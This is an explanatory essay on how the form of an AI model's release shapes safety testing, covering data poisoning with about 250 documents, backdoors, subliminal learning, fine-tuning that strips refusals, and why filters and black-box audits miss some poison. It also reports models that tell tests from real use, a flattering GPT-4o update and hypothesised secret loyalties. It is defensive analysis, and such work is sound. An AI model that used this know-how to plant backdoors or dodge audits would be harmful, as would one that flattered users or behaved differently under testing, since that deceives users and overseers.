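# Safety testing requirements conditioned on how an AI model is released

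## What can a developer release, and what can be tested?

The developer of an AI model can publish the data it learned from, publish the model itself as a file anyone can download, or keep the file and sell access over the internet. Governments and researchers disagree about whether that choice should change the safety tests a developer has to pass before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary vetting plan of August 2026 would cover the top closed models and leave out those with downloadable weights. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies.

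### From raw data to a hosted service

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of producing a large language model.

A model starts as training data, an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, which the developer cleans, deduplicates and filters for harmful material. Someone who receives only the data can read it, search it and, with enough money, train their own model on it. The Pile, an open dataset of 1,346 gigabytes, is small enough for many groups to store. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that it has been used in many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA. A fault in a public dataset can therefore end up in models whose developers had no contact with whoever caused it.

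Pretraining comes next. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The training software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what follows with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody can read the resulting weights the way a programmer reads code. Anyone who receives the pretrained weights can run the model, examine its internal workings and train it further. At this stage the model continues text fluently, but the developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

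Fine-tuning is further training on much less data. The developer may supply worked examples of good answers, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. Some researchers have made highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model's output. By a released model, most people mean the fine-tuned version, which chats, follows instructions and refuses some requests. But anyone who receives the weights can fine-tune them again to change the model's behaviour in any way, including removing the refusals. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, said in its 2024 report on open weights that such customisation typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and expected the gap to widen.

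The developer or other people may also make compressed copies of a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Pruning deletes some of the weights. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, so the result is strictly a new model. Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes of graphics memory. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running it with room for long inputs takes 12 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $300,000. At 8 bits per weight, the weights fill 405 gigabytes and can be loaded on 8 chips, which cost about $200,000. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, run on a personal computer.

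Finally, the developer may keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Customers can send requests and read the replies. The model usually comes with filters on inputs and outputs, web access and other tools. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer adjusts a copy of the model without releasing the weights. Solaiman and colleagues warn that this kind of fine-tuning can override a closed model's safety training, sometimes when the customer means no harm.

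### Why "open" is a range

The accurate term for most downloadable models is "open-weight", although people often call them "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few limits on use. Most downloadable models come without their training data or training code, and some, such as Meta's Llama models, have restrictive licences. For testing, the missing data matters more than the licence, because an outsider can inspect an open-weight model's internals but cannot check what data it was trained on.

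The idea that release has degrees goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which set out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Each level had existing examples. Google's image generator Imagen was fully closed, so outsiders could not use it at all. Midjourney offered hosted access, which let users type prompts into an interface and do little else. The research collective EleutherAI made GPT-J fully open by publishing everything about the model, including its data. Staged release fits the list less well because it describes a schedule rather than an amount of access. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

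*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adopted the scale, with the label "open source" loosely covering the top two levels, and called the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". The 2026 scale from Bengio and colleagues has seven levels. It drops staged release, separates an API that only answers queries from one that allows fine-tuning, and divides the most open releases by whether the licence restricts use. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community, counts as fully open on the 2023 scale but falls one level short on the 2026 scale, so a legal duty that began at "fully open" would cover it only if the drafters used the 2023 definition.

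A single scale also doesn't show which components are released. Solaiman groups these components by use: the model itself, material that helps others analyse its risks (training data, documentation, evaluation results), and material that helps others rebuild it (training code, settings, logs). The categories overlap, since training data is also needed to rebuild a model exactly. But a developer can still publish its evaluation results and keep its training code private, so two "open-weight" releases may differ considerably in how much an outsider can find out.

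In later work, she and her colleagues argue that debate has focused too narrowly on release. They emphasize access, which depends on whether people have the hardware and money to use a component, whether they have the skills and software, and whether it does anything useful for them. Many university groups cannot afford an open-weight model that needs $300,000 of chips, while anyone with a browser can use a closed model through a free chat window. This is a fair correction, but it has limits as a guide to safety rules, because the cost of using published weights can fall at any time and the developer cannot raise it again. People can rent the chips, and compressing the model lowers the cost further.

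### Backdoors and three kinds of test

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. Picture a coding assistant that writes sound code for everyone, except that when a certain phrase appears in the request it leaves a security hole. An attacker can plant such a behaviour by slipping material into the training data, which is called data poisoning, or by altering the weights later on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models more often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across borders, and that such long supply chains make it easier for a single participant to introduce something harmful. (Who attacks whom also varies with the release form.)

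Testers can look for backdoors and other dangers in three places, one of which is the training data. They need access to the data, preferably with a record of where each part came from, so they can search it for suspicious or harmful material, ideally before any model is trained on it. The main obstacle is size, and in 2023 Solaiman found few tools for analysing datasets this large. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from filtered data, so a clean dataset does not establish how the model will behave.

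A black-box test needs only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, so it works on any model that runs. The tester poses dangerous requests, or sets tasks that would reveal a dangerous skill, and scores the replies. These tests are weak at detecting backdoors, because a well-hidden one leaves the model's answers looking normal until an input contains the trigger, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous capability can therefore go unnoticed before deployment.

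A white-box test needs the weights as well. The tester can examine them directly or record the activity inside the network as it runs, looking for signs that don't appear in the output. These methods are at an early stage, and interpretability, the study of what a model's internals are computing, had seen little use in production systems when Bengio and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2026. Some APIs give partial access by returning the scores a model gave to each possible next word, which provides more information than a reply but much less than the weights.

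The table sets out what an outsider can do with each form when the developer publishes nothing else.

| Release form | Inspection of data | Black-box test | White-box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Only after training a model on it | Only after training a model on it |
| Pretrained weights | No | Yes, before any safety training | Yes |
| Fine-tuned weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service | Only the customer's own examples | Yes, before and after fine-tuning | No |
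| Query access only | No | Yes | No |

This table does not cover the developer. A developer that trained the model itself has the data and the weights whatever it publishes, so a regulator could require white-box tests of a closed model, run by the developer's own staff or by an auditor with special access. The form of release determines how much anyone else can check. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose open release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Having more people examine a model makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed.

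Black-box scores need some care in comparison. A test through a hosted service measures the model with its filters on, while a test of downloaded weights measures the model without filters unless the tester adds them, which a hostile user would not do.

### What the developer can still do after release

Publishing weights costs the developer three abilities: to monitor use, to correct faults and to withdraw the model.

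Whoever hosts a model can check customers' identities, watch for abuse and block accounts. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could study and counter attempts to get round the safeguards. Downloaded weights run on the user's own or rented machines, so the developer cannot see how they are used. NTIA acknowledges that this is a reason for a hospital or bank with confidential records to choose downloadable weights.

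Hosted and open-weight models differ most in how well a developer can correct them after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a fault, OpenAI could publish a repaired version but could not make anyone install it, and products built on the old weights would keep the fault until their makers updated them.

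How a model is released affects whether its developer can withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but was able to comply. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done so. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to work without any central party that could stop it. A takedown probably has more effect on the largest models, which tend to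 need commercial data centres. Published training data has the same problem, and models already trained on it also stay in circulation.

A closed release is reversible only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would hold against the most capable attackers.

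How a model is released affects when it has to be tested. A developer can fix a fault in a hosted model after a user complains, but with open weights, any fault missed before publication stays in the copies people have already downloaded. NTIA noted that most research on what open-weight models can do uses models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may come only after its release. Staged release partly addresses this problem by having the developer offer the model through an API first and watch how people use it, while it can still change its plans for publishing the weights.

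### Three possible rules

One option is to require the same tests for every form of release. A dangerous capability is dangerous wherever the weights are, and a uniform rule gives developers no reason to pick a release form for its lighter requirements. But it is hard to choose tests that suit every form. If a hosted service can be tested with its filters on, the results reveal little about the weights without those filters. Tests designed for a hostile user who can retrain the model would hold a query-only service responsible for a danger its customers cannot create. A dataset has no behaviour to test until somebody trains a model on it.

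Another option is to require different tests for each form of release, depending on what the recipient can do with it. Testers would inspect released data, test modified copies of released weights, and test the filters and monitoring of a hosted service. Bengio and colleagues lean toward this approach for open weights. They say developers should apply the methods already used for closed models and then test further, because users can remove the protections. Under such a rule, somebody must decide which form a release takes, and that form can change. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 began as a hosted product and moved to an API seven months later.

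The remaining option is to exempt some forms of release, as the White House reportedly plans to do with open weights. Such an exemption is easy to confuse with a capability threshold that open models happen to fall below. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe open models as not yet matching the top US ones. If that is the reason for exempting them, a threshold would also exempt them today but would cover an open model once it caught up, whereas an exemption by form of release would continue to apply. The White House had still not published its framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders cannot yet establish.

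## How do the threats differ between forms of release?

Tying safety tests to the form of release makes sense only because the form changes who can do harm, and to whom. It affects integrity threats and misuse threats differently. In an integrity threat, someone has secretly altered the data or the model, and the model's users are the victims. In a misuse threat, the user is the attacker, and the model may be exactly what its developer meant to build.

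### When the user is the victim, and when the user is the attacker

A hypothetical company, Alder, has trained a coding model called Wren. Someone tampered with the training data, so Wren writes sound code for everyone except one supplier of hospital software, whose code it leaves open to intruders. Alder, unaware of this, tests Wren for misuse by asking for malware and for help breaking into networks, and Wren refuses every time. That result is accurate, but the test doesn't detect the backdoor because none of the requests involved code like the supplier's.

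Now suppose nobody tampered with anything. Alder can show where all its data came from, and specialists who examine the weights find no sign of tampering. Then a criminal downloads Wren, retrains it to stop refusing and uses it to look for security holes in a hospital's network. The integrity test was also accurate, since it confirmed that Wren was the model Alder meant to build, but that did not prevent the criminal from misusing it.

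The defences also differ, because in an integrity threat the user is on the defender's side. The software supplier wants the repaired version and will run a scanner if someone provides one, whereas the criminal will remove whatever protection Alder adds. NTIA similarly concluded in the *Public Safety* chapter of its 2024 report that security holes are easier to prevent when the organisation deploying a model doesn't want them than when it intends harm.

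Some cases involve both misuse and an integrity threat. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher planted text in public code that DeepSeek R1 trained on, which let users get past the model's safeguards. DeepSeek was the victim of the tampering, but its own users could exploit it. Misuse can also turn into an integrity threat. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that one malicious modification can reach many people once its maker shares it. Some of them won't know that the safeguards are gone.

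### What an attacker can plant

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run, and is fairly easy to detect with ordinary benchmarks and performance monitoring. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, through systematic bias, a simple backdoor or a secret loyalty.

Systematic bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, worries them least. It affects many answers, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions, though it is harder to agree on what counts as neutral or to remove the bias. They worry more about simple backdoors, which they consider feasible already. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would covertly pursue the attacker's interests in many kinds of situations. When they wrote, they thought models lacked the awareness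 and independence to do this but might gain them soon.

A simple backdoor and a secret loyalty differ mostly in how capable the model is. An attacker might use the same kind of poisoning for both, producing a crude bias in a weak model and scheming in a stronger one. If so, a developer can't learn much about a large model from a clean test result on a small model trained on the same data.

Banerjee and Aarne rank training data first among the entry points. Pretraining data is the easiest to reach because much of it is public, and in one experiment by Anthropic researchers 250 planted documents were enough. But an outsider cannot control whether the planted material gets past the developer's filters. The data for later fine-tuning is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the company. That person can see how the filters work, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies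 vet this data less carefully.

Direct changes to the weights rank lower. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record its error at each point, so crude damage appears as a sudden jump in error. The exception is a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. The recommended defense against swaps is to use checksums, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if the file does.

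This ranking suits a developer guarding its own training run, but it fits downloaded weights much less well. A supplier that gets Wren from a hosting site does not have Alder's saved copies or error records, so it cannot see a jump that Alder would notice at once. A stranger can also carry out a kind of swap without breaking into Alder, by uploading an altered Wren under a similar name. Altered copies therefore probably belong near the top of the list for published weights.

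### One model in five forms

| Release form | Likely attacker | Point of entry | Victim | What a defender can inspect | Can anyone correct the fault later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Integrity: an outsider who can edit public sources, or a dishonest publisher. Misuse: someone with the means to train a harmful model | Integrity: the pages and code that the dataset draws on. Misuse: hazardous material in the dataset | Integrity: developers who train on it, and their users. Misuse: the public | Every document, but not the behaviour of a model trained on them | Partly. The publisher can clean the dataset, but existing copies and models keep the fault |
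| Pretrained weights | Integrity: a data poisoner or an insider. Misuse: a user who trains the model towards harm | Integrity: pretraining data or training systems. Misuse: the downloaded file | Integrity: companies that build on the model, and their users. Misuse: the public | Weights and behaviour, but not the data | Only where companies adopt a new version and repeat their own fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned weights | Integrity: an insider, or a stranger who republishes an altered copy. Misuse: a user who removes the refusals | Integrity: fine-tuning data or a hosting site. Misuse: the downloaded file | Integrity: people who run the model. Misuse: the public | Weights, behaviour and any published checksum, but not the data | Only where users install a new version |
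| Fine-tuning service | Integrity: someone who tampers with an honest customer's examples. Misuse: the customer | The examples that the customer uploads | Integrity: the customer and its users. Misuse: the public | Provider: uploads, the tuned copy and its traffic. Customer: its own examples and the replies | Yes. The provider can retrain or delete the tuned copy |
| Query access only | Integrity: an insider or intruder at the provider. Misuse: the customer | Integrity: the provider's data and servers. Misuse: requests | Integrity: every customer. Misuse: the public | Provider: everything. Customer: replies only | Yes, for all customers at once |

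If Alder publishes only the data it used to train Wren, the stranger who tampered with that data can affect every company that trains on it. Those companies can read all of the data, but the planted examples may look like ordinary code, and a company that finds them only after training has to retrain its model.

If Alder publishes the pretrained weights, the hospital software supplier can build its own assistant on them. Without the training data, the supplier cannot trace an odd result back to the documents that caused it. When Alder finds the fault and publishes a clean version of Wren, the supplier has to change the base model, repeat its own fine-tuning and test the product again. A criminal can also use the pretrained weights, and does not need to remove any refusals because the model has not yet been trained to refuse.

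Releasing the fine-tuned weights adds two groups of possible attackers, employees with access to the fine-tuning examples and anyone who republishes an altered copy of Wren. Alder can publish a checksum for the genuine file, but this protects only customers who check it. The threat of misuse depends partly on Wren's size. Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a threat from well-resourced attackers.

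If Alder sells fine-tuning as a service, an attacker can act only through the uploaded examples. A criminal can upload harmful examples. An honest customer can also upload examples that somebody else has tampered with, which can put a backdoor in the customer's own copy of Wren. Alder can inspect the uploads in either case.

With query access, the criminal can only send requests, but the integrity threat is concentrated on Alder's servers. An intruder who replaces Wren there reaches every customer, and no customer has a file to check. Banerjee and Aarne want providers to regularly check the model they are serving against a reference checksum. Alder could restore the right model quickly, but it could not take back the code that the wrong one had already written. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with an invented scenario, set in 2028, in which an AI company finds out after nine months that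 its coding model was compromised, and its customers have to treat every system they updated in that time as suspect.

Query access makes a fault easiest to correct, but customers are also least able to find it. That limits an argument from Tse and colleagues, who would require extra precautions at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. Their argument is sound for misuse but much weaker for integrity, because restrictions on customers do not stop an intruder or a dishonest employee from altering the model.

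An outsider's position also limits which backdoor defences they can use. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defences. Nearly 60% work on a finished model, and these are the only ones available to someone who has downloaded the weights. A third require control of the training process, and fewer than 5% act before training or combine stages. *SoK* treats defending a finished model as the worst case, because the attack has already succeeded by then.

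### Fine-tuning services are partly open

Customers of a fine-tuning service can change how a closed model behaves, and the same ability is the main reason for testing open-weight models differently. A law that sorted models into open and closed would probably still count such a model as closed, because its weights never leave the developer. In *Illusory Safety*, a study from the research group FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost nearly all their refusals when fine-tuned through these services, much as an open-weight model did. They recommend that developers assess every model that customers can fine-tune, open or closed, as if it were the most dangerous version that fine-tuning could produce.

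Still, the provider of such a service has options that a publisher of weights lacks. NTIA mentions screening what customers send and mixing safety examples into their training data. There is some evidence that this kind of control helps prevent the accidental loss of safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared open models with versions of GPT-4o-mini tuned through OpenAI's service on two ordinary datasets. The tuned versions were slightly safer on average than the original, whereas the open models tended to become less safe. OpenAI's logs recorded a safety evaluation of the tuned model. The scores varied a good deal, and this was one small model in mid-2025. But taken with the FAR.AI result, the comparison suggests that a provider can protect careless customers more easily than stop hostile ones.

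These services also differ in how much they let a customer change. *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, announced a service that lets customers start from early versions of Amazon's Nova models, including ones from partway through pretraining. Such a customer gets something close to pretrained weights, under Amazon's terms. AWS has since also offered open-weight models for customisation, so a customer may be using Amazon's machines to fine-tune a model that anyone can download.

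OpenAI, by contrast, has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, according to a May 2026 update to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Their existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. A rule that applied only to companies currently selling fine-tuning would therefore not cover altered models that remain in use after a company stops selling it.

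### Who altered the model?

A law could require Alder to search Wren for backdoors before release and report the result. Whether this would help the hospital software supplier depends on who altered Wren.

If Alder planted the backdoor itself, the test may do more harm than good, because Alder can leave the trigger out of its inputs and the supplier gets a clean report to rely on. Banerjee and Aarne take this possibility seriously because senior executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. One precedent they cite for concentrated power without accountability is Volkswagen, which cheated on its emissions tests.

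If Alder is honest and somebody else got into its data or systems, the test is worth having. Alder wants to find the fault, and nobody is better placed to look, because Alder has the data, the training records and the weights. It may still miss the fault, and if an employee was responsible, that employee could even be working on the test.

If a stranger altered a copy of Wren after release, Alder's report is accurate for the original file but does not cover the altered copy. Requiring the stranger to test the copy would not help, because a stranger who planted a backdoor has the same reason to hide it as a dishonest developer has.

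Requiring developers to test their own models therefore helps only when the developer is honest but has been compromised. This may well be the most common case. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, and all of these attackers except corrupt executives are working against the company.

Independent testing helps with some of the remaining problems. An outside tester can try inputs that a dishonest Alder did not prepare for. But black-box tests are weak against backdoors, so the tester needs the weights and preferably the training data, and a dishonest developer could hand over a cleaned-up dataset. Records made during training that the company cannot alter afterwards would make this harder. The tester can also publish the checksum of the file it examined, so that the supplier can recognize an altered copy by its different checksum.

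Outsiders can also check how well a developer's tests work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. If a developer's tests missed a backdoor planted in such an exercise, a regulator would have reason to give less weight to its reports of finding none. NTIA expected third-party evaluation to be difficult to organise, partly because evaluations differ and nobody can yet list all the ways a model might fail.

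### How practitioners get their models, and what they check

All of this matters more because many people build on models that somebody else made. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry between April and July 2023. Of these, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, while 24.3% used no third-party models. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so the sample leans towards those who build things themselves.

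In the same survey, only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access their training data. But 10% of respondents with private datasets got more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker who could not access a company's files could still reach the websites the data came from. Academic work fits these conditions rather poorly. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 20 assumed an attacker who could alter 10–30% of the training data, but few respondents drew a share in that range from public sources.

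In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla ran a more recent survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Of the developers who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models, or about 40% and 45% of the whole sample. Spending data suggests a much smaller role for open models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January. These figures exclude anyone who downloads a model for free and runs it on their own machines.

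Few of these people examine what they download. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. The most common way to verify a base model was to read its labels and description on the platform, which 60.0% of publishers and 40.0% of users did. Only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users inspected weights or carried out a manual audit. Attempts to trace a model's ancestry often failed, and 45.3% of users named undocumented base models as an obstacle. Only about one in 14 of the invited publishers and one in 19 of the invited users took part. If those who did care more than most about where models come from, the survey overstates how often people check.

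*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined the use of 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe. At least one open-source project referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, and other people had fine-tuned 419 further models from flagged ones. None of the recurring patterns the study found in how developers load these models included a check of where the model came from. A flag does not prove an attack, since many flags concern file formats that can run hidden code when someone opens the file, whether or not anyone has put such code there.

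Hosting sites scan for such problems. In the survey for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), 39 of 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with security scanners. The scanners behind Nguyen and colleagues' database look for dangerous code and suspicious changes to a model's architecture, but a backdoor that Wren had learned from its training data would involve neither.

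## What should be tested before training data is published?

Suppose Alder publishes the billion documents it used to train Wren and keeps the model private. There is no behaviour to test until someone trains a model on the documents, and any harm then depends on the data, the model and how it was trained. Alder may never learn who trained it.

A dataset can do harm even if no one has tampered with it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, it turned out that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic had access to the model it had trained, but the publisher of a dataset has to anticipate such effects in models that other people have not trained yet.

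### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker can poison a model with a fixed number of documents, however much text the model trains on. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That assumption made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and the same percentage would require an implausible number of documents.

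The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

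The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work reliably at any size with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A rule that cleared any dataset with less than 0.1% suspect material would therefore have cleared every poisoned pretraining set in the main experiment. The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

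The number 250 deserves less weight than it usually gets. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has only been through pretraining. Anthropic notes in its summary that earlier studies found it harder to plant insecure code or to get past a model's safeguards, and that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion weights. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

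### Traits in data that never mentions them

Someone who reads the right document can spot gibberish after a strange phrase, but reading would not help with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, then ask the student about cats. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, a student fine-tuned only on lists of numbers came to share its teacher's preference for owls.

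The effect depended on a shared starting model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues reported that the preference passed between models built on the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) went further, arguing on theoretical grounds that teacher and student must start from the same weights.

That claim now looks too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer under every condition tested, including between models with different starting weights, training data and architecture, though not in every pair of models. When the student learned from generated numbers, transfer was usually far weaker without a shared starting model. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more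 than any control student did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, with a median rise of less than one percentage point. Most of these models had 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

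A student model can also pick up a backdoor this way, not just a harmless animal preference. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher model a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student built from the same base model and trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A plain text dataset does not include these, so the result overstates the effect a published file of numbers would have.

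A publisher mainly needs to know which model wrote the text. If Alder's dataset includes answers written by a popular open-weight model, the companies most at risk are those that fine-tune that same model, even if nothing in the answers looks wrong.

### The arithmetic of filtering

The obvious precaution is to filter the dataset before publishing it. Publishers already do this to keep hazardous knowledge out of models, but poisoned data can be free of such knowledge, so removing poisoned data requires a different filter.

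Suppose that Alder's filter catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, and that Alder deletes everything flagged.

| Planted documents | Planted documents left | Clean documents lost from a billion | Flagged documents for each real catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 or 3 | About 1 million | About 4,000 |
| 25,000 | 250 | About 1 million | About 41 |

This filter is more than good enough against 250 documents. A filter that caught only 60% of them would leave 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. To leave 250 documents behind, the attacker must plant 250 divided by the share the filter misses, which is 25,000 documents if it catches 99% and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%.

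Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for an imagined model trained on 100 trillion tokens and conclude that filters need to be extraordinarily accurate. With a filter that catches 99.9%, the attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. This is harder than the small percentage makes it seem, because the attacker has to get all of that text into places the publisher will collect from, and Anthropic thinks this kind of access was already the attacker's main difficulty. Planting more text also makes the attack easier to notice. In the table, a reviewer would find a planted document in every 41 flagged documents instead of every 4,000, and could use one confirmed example to search for others.

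Alder loses a million clean documents to false alarms. Checking them by hand instead of deleting them would take one person about eight years of working time, at a minute per document. Losing a million documents out of a billion may be acceptable, unless the filter keeps flagging the same sort of document, such as those written in unusual dialects or rare programming languages.

Real filters can be much worse than 0.1%. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for datasets of images with text against 19 kinds of attack. It removed 98.4% of poisoned examples on average, along with 5.4% of clean ones. At those rates, Alder would lose 54 million clean documents and keep 400 of the 25,000 planted ones. The filter also removed examples from datasets with no poison, and it failed against some attackers who had designed their poison to evade it.

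That failure shows a weakness in the table's assumption that each planted document has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Documents written by one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch all of them or none, which an average catch rate doesn't show.

### Which planted data do filters catch?

In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), some poisoned datasets passed all 11 data-level checks tried on them, but similar checks worked well on other poisoned data. When the poisoned examples contained an odd trigger word, a simple count of word frequencies and a language model acting as judge each found all of them. A judge told what to look for also found every example in a dataset designed to give a model Hitler's persona, and every example in a dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word count found none. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*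 (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) also reports that monitoring a dataset identified poisoned examples even at low concentrations, although false alarms made up a larger share of the flags as the concentration fell.

Filters seem to catch an attack when a single document reveals it through an odd word or a telling fact that they can search for. The datasets that got through contained ordinary-looking text whose effect came from many examples together. Most of them consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the effect's strength depended on how much of the dataset was poisoned. A stranger who edits a few web pages could hardly poison such a large share of Alder's billion documents, but a supplier who sells Alder a complete fine-tuning set could poison that much of the set, and so could a dishonest publisher.

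An attack that poisons only a small share of the training data may not be visible. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models a secret response by poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens. The response appeared nowhere in the training data, so a filter that searched for it would have found nothing. The researchers needed to know the model's architecture in advance.

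### Source records

If the most evasive poison has to come from someone who controls a large part of a dataset, it helps to know who supplied each part. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable web address and a timestamp for each document collected from the internet, and the model that wrote each synthetic document. They also recommend logging every change and filter applied to the data, and checking material from outside suppliers more closely. These measures are meant for developers' own training data, but a publisher could release the same records with a dataset.

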